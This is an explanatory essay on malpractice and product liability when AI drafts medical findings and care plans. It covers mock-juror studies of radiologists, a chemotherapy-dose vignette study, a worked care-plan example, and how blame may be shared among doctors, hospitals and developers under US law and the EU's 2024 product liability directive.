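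American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a care plan, because the plan's content is also what the software is designed to produce.

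### When the AI found what the doctor missed

In a study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects blame. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

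Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had found the abnormality, or that it had missed it too, and some of these also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
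| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist's case suffered far more when the AI was right than it benefited when the AI was wrong. The drop from 56% to 50% when the AI was wrong is small enough to be chance in a study of this size.

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks the figure helped because people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. It isn't obvious that the figure should have helped so much. Jurors learn something about the AI from it, but whether a careful radiologist would have seen this bleed depends on the scan.

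Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI found the abnormality, because that suggests the abnormality was visible. But they see only the flag that turned out to be right. If nine in ten of the AI's flags were false alarms, a radiologist would have to dismiss most of them to do the job properly, and would occasionally dismiss a correct one.

Using AI can lower a radiologist's total risk of blame even if each bleed she misses is more likely to be blamed on her. Suppose she would miss ten bleeds without AI. The AI flags eight of them, and she accepts six of the flags. She now misses four bleeds, two that the AI flagged and two that it also missed. At the study's rates, a juror would side with the patient in an average of 5.6 of the ten cases without AI and 2.5 of the four with it. Her total risk would rise only if she rejected at least seven of the eight correct flags.

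### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

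Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. The figure was 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

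In the double reading, the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort, the independence or both. Adding a group of jurors who read about a radiologist looking twice after seeing the AI's result would have separated these explanations. The difference matters because a doctor could record a quick first opinion in much less time than it takes to do the whole reading twice. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer, and left it to each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the time.

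The radiologist in the vignette made the same mistake twice, so the second reading did not prevent or lessen the patient's injury. Trials of whether the doctor or the AI should go first have given mixed results for accuracy, so a hospital that has the doctor go first could gain some legal protection without reducing errors.

### Following or rejecting advice on treatment

Errors in treatment advice are often less clear-cut than a missed bleed that someone later finds. Tacconelli and colleagues had participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

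| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The German physicians were there because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American jurors hear experts hired by each side. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

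Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. So the AI's support raised the rating at least as much as following normal practice did. Some legal scholars had instead expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

These effects are all modest. The gain of 0.42 is about a quarter of the typical spread between participants. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most people found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law isn't necessarily a barrier to medical AI. They add that a doctor who overrules standard advice from an AI should firmly believe that her alternative is significantly better.

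### What a mock jury leaves out

None of these participants heard a witness. In a trial, the radiologist's lawyer could call an expert to explain how faint the bleed was, or how many false alarms the AI had raised that week. The patient's lawyer could then call an expert who spotted the bleed at once. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

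Participants in the 2026 study decided alone, without the discussion that takes place in a real jury. If twelve jurors voted independently at the study's rates, at least seven would initially side with the patient about 95% of the time after a single reading and 47% of the time after a double reading. The 22-point gap in individual votes would become a 48-point gap in initial jury majorities. Discussion could then widen or narrow that gap, and many states require more than a simple majority for a verdict.

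Tacconelli and colleagues analysed responses from 1,202 of the 2,291 Americans who took part, after excluding people who didn't finish or who failed attention checks. A court can't remove a juror's vote in this way, which is another difference between the study and a real trial.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but expectations about juries still affect them. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings can inform decisions about buying AI, setting workflows and settling cases. But hospitals could mistakenly treat a percentage from one brain scan as a forecast. Tacconelli and colleagues used vignettes partly because there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

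### Three lawsuits over one care plan

Each experiment concerned a single finding or dose. Suppose instead that software drafts a twelve-item plan for the man with pneumonia, his doctor reviews it, and he is harmed in one of three ways.

| | The doctor signs a wrong item | The doctor rejects a right item | The doctor misses an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The draft gives levofloxacin at full dose despite his weak kidneys, and he has a seizure | The draft includes an early clotting test, she deletes it, and he bleeds | The draft has no clotting test, she doesn't add one, and he bleeds |
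| What the record shows | Her approval of the dose, beside a kidney result that contradicts it | The test in the draft and its deletion under her name | A plan that she and the software both treated as complete |
| Her likely defence | She reasonably relied on a tool her hospital provided | She had a reason to leave the test out | Even the software didn't suggest it |
| Closest experimental result | Jurors rated unusual care as more reasonable when AI had advised it | Nearly 75% sided with the patient when AI had found the bleed | 50% sided with the patient when AI had missed it too |

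The experimental result fits the wrong dose poorly, because a nonstandard cancer dose might help some patients, whereas there is no good reason to ignore this man's kidneys. An expert witness would say that any careful doctor checks them. The software's log might also record how long she had the plan open. Forty seconds for twelve items would look bad, even if she had spent half an hour with the patient beforehand.

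The deleted test is the simplest case for the patient's lawyer to present, because the lawyer can put the draft and the signed plan side by side and ask why the clinician removed the test. If the clinician had written "clinic will check clotting tomorrow", the same record would help her by showing that she had thought about the risk. Without a reason on file, she has to reconstruct one years later. The software company faces little risk from this lawsuit because its product gave the right advice.

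Because the doctor and the software both missed the test, the record shows no disagreement between them. The patient needs an expert to explain that a careful doctor would have added the test. Jurors may sympathise with the doctor because the software missed it too, or they might blame her for trusting the software too much. If the ordering system warned her about combining levofloxacin and warfarin when she signed the plan, her override would be evidence that she knew of the danger.

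If real jurors behave like mock jurors, the law puts more pressure on doctors to keep what the AI suggests than to look for what it left out. For safety, the stronger pressure should be to look for omissions, because they made up most of the potentially severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice.

### Why a plan leaves more disagreements on record

A drug alert concerns one hazard, so a doctor's response to it puts at most one disagreement on record, whereas her response to a twelve-item plan can record up to twelve. If she changes or removes one item in ten, there will be an average of 1.2 disagreements per plan, and about 72% of plans will have at least one. Over 1,000 plans, that makes 1,200 recorded departures from the AI's advice. Even if 95% of them were right, 60 were wrong, and any of those could end up in court if the patient came to harm.

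Hospitals already store long records of overridden alerts, so the number of recorded overrides need not rise if care plans replace alerts. But jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting part of a plan than for overriding an alert. Most alerts are false alarms, and a doctor's lawyer can use the system's own statistics to prove it. If 98% of a plan's items are right, similar statistics could make the doctor look worse for rejecting one. A fairer statistic would be how often the AI is wrong when a doctor disagrees with it, which could be much higher than 2%. Hospitals would have to collect that figure before anyone sued.

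*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings, including its false positives, with the images. The equivalent for care plans would be keeping every draft. Deleting drafts would spare doctors some difficult questions, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the software advised, which a patient would need to sue the software's maker.

Doctors may respond by leaving doubtful items in the AI's plan. An unnecessary blood test will rarely lead to a lawsuit, but deleting any test might. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, found that doctors were already worried about the legal risk of departing from AI advice. This caution would look like automation bias in the data, but training doctors to spot AI errors wouldn't fix it.

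If she recorded her main worries before seeing the draft, she would have some of the protection that the double reading gave the radiologist. But if she wrote "on warfarin, watch for bleeding" and then approved a plan that left out the clotting test, her note could hurt her by showing that she knew what to look for.

### Who should answer for the harm

Blame has traditionally fallen on the clinician who signs the care plan, because she has met the patient, holds the licence and can change the plan. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents America's medical licensing authorities, took the same view in 2024, saying that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Courts seem to have leaned the same way. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of British and Irish law, found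 them reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

Holding the doctor liable works reasonably well for a single alert, which she can check in seconds, but it becomes less fair and less useful as the care plan gets longer. Reviewers in the guardrailed AMIE study left most of the cases with a serious problem unresolved. The threat of a lawsuit can make a doctor try harder, but it doesn't give her the information in a scanned letter that the software failed to read.

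The main argument for moving more responsibility to developers as the AI's scope widens is that a developer can see the same error across thousands of patients and correct it for all of them, while each doctor sees it once or twice. A developer that pays for the harm also has a reason to test for omissions before selling the product. But developers don't control how hospitals use their software, and the maker of a general chatbot may not know that a doctor has pasted in a case and asked for a plan.

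There is a strong case that hospitals should share the blame, because they control the conditions of review. They choose the software, connect it to their records and decide how many plans a doctor must approve in an hour. If a hospital allows two minutes for each plan, it's hard to see why the doctor alone should be blamed for not noticing that a plan left something out.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

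Sharing responsibility makes most sense if each party answers for the errors it could best have prevented. In the example, the developer would answer for a full dose that contradicts a kidney result in the record, and the doctor would answer for deleting the clotting test without a reason. Blame for the missing test depends on why it was missing. If the hospital never connected its scanned letters to the software, much of the blame belongs to the hospital, but if the software had the letter and ignored it, the developer should carry more. Proving which happened would require the software's logs and probably an expert, so shared responsibility can make lawsuits slower and more expensive.

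Insurance and contracts can then change who pays. A vendor may require the hospital to cover the vendor's legal costs, or a small company may have too little money to pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. These aren't malpractice policies, but a developer whose insurer adopted the exclusions could have no cover for injuries its software caused. Utah addresses this by requiring insurance or self-insurance in its prescribing pilots.

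### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has moved further towards making developers pay. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly covers software and applies to products that first reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. It may be hard to tell which directive governs a language model that was on sale before the 2026 date and has changed several times since.

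Under the new rules, an injured patient must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A better version released later doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

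Several provisions bear directly on AI-drafted care plans:

- If a defect and a third party's mistake both contributed to the harm, the company's liability to the patient does not shrink. A doctor's signature on a bad plan therefore wouldn't reduce what the company owes.
- A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.
- Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court must presume a defect.
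- If the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove, he may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.
- A company that still controls its software can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires.

Under the rule on foreseeable use, if a company knows that busy doctors approve most plans after a quick look, a court might decide that it should have designed the software to be safe when used that way. A warning to check every item might then give the company little protection. This is an inference, and courts haven't yet had a chance to apply the new rules.

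In the example, the patient would have a fairly strong claim against the developer over the full dose of levofloxacin. He would have no claim against the developer over the deleted clotting test, because the software got that right, so he would have to sue the doctor or hospital under national law. The claim over the missing test is the hardest of the three. He could argue that people are entitled to expect a plan to deal with a well-known interaction, while the company could reply that its software had warned that the medicines list might be incomplete.

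Developers may also argue that a bad plan is bad information rather than a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because it had printed harmful health advice. The article told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. The argument looks weaker for planning software, because software counts as a product under the new directive and this software's purpose is to give advice, but a court may well have to settle the point.

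Hospitals could also count as manufacturers. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own planning tool, or substantially modifies one it has bought, might therefore owe compensation even if it was not careless. If the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also seek compensation from its importer or its representative in the EU.

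### Uneven national laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which countries must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December, although consultation on a draft had ended in November. A list in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), updated in August, showed that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws and that eight other countries, including Germany, had published bills.

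A patient in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law can't rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that plainly excludes the claim.

National laws will also differ once they exist. Companies can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues report that most countries with published bills or laws keep this defence, while Finland's draft does not. A developer might use the defence for a language model's rare and unpredictable errors, but it would be less convincing for omissions, which researchers have already documented. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product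 Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to sue in whichever country favours them most.

The directive leaves negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act sets duties for developers and for organisations that use high-risk systems, but it doesn't give injured patients a right to compensation.
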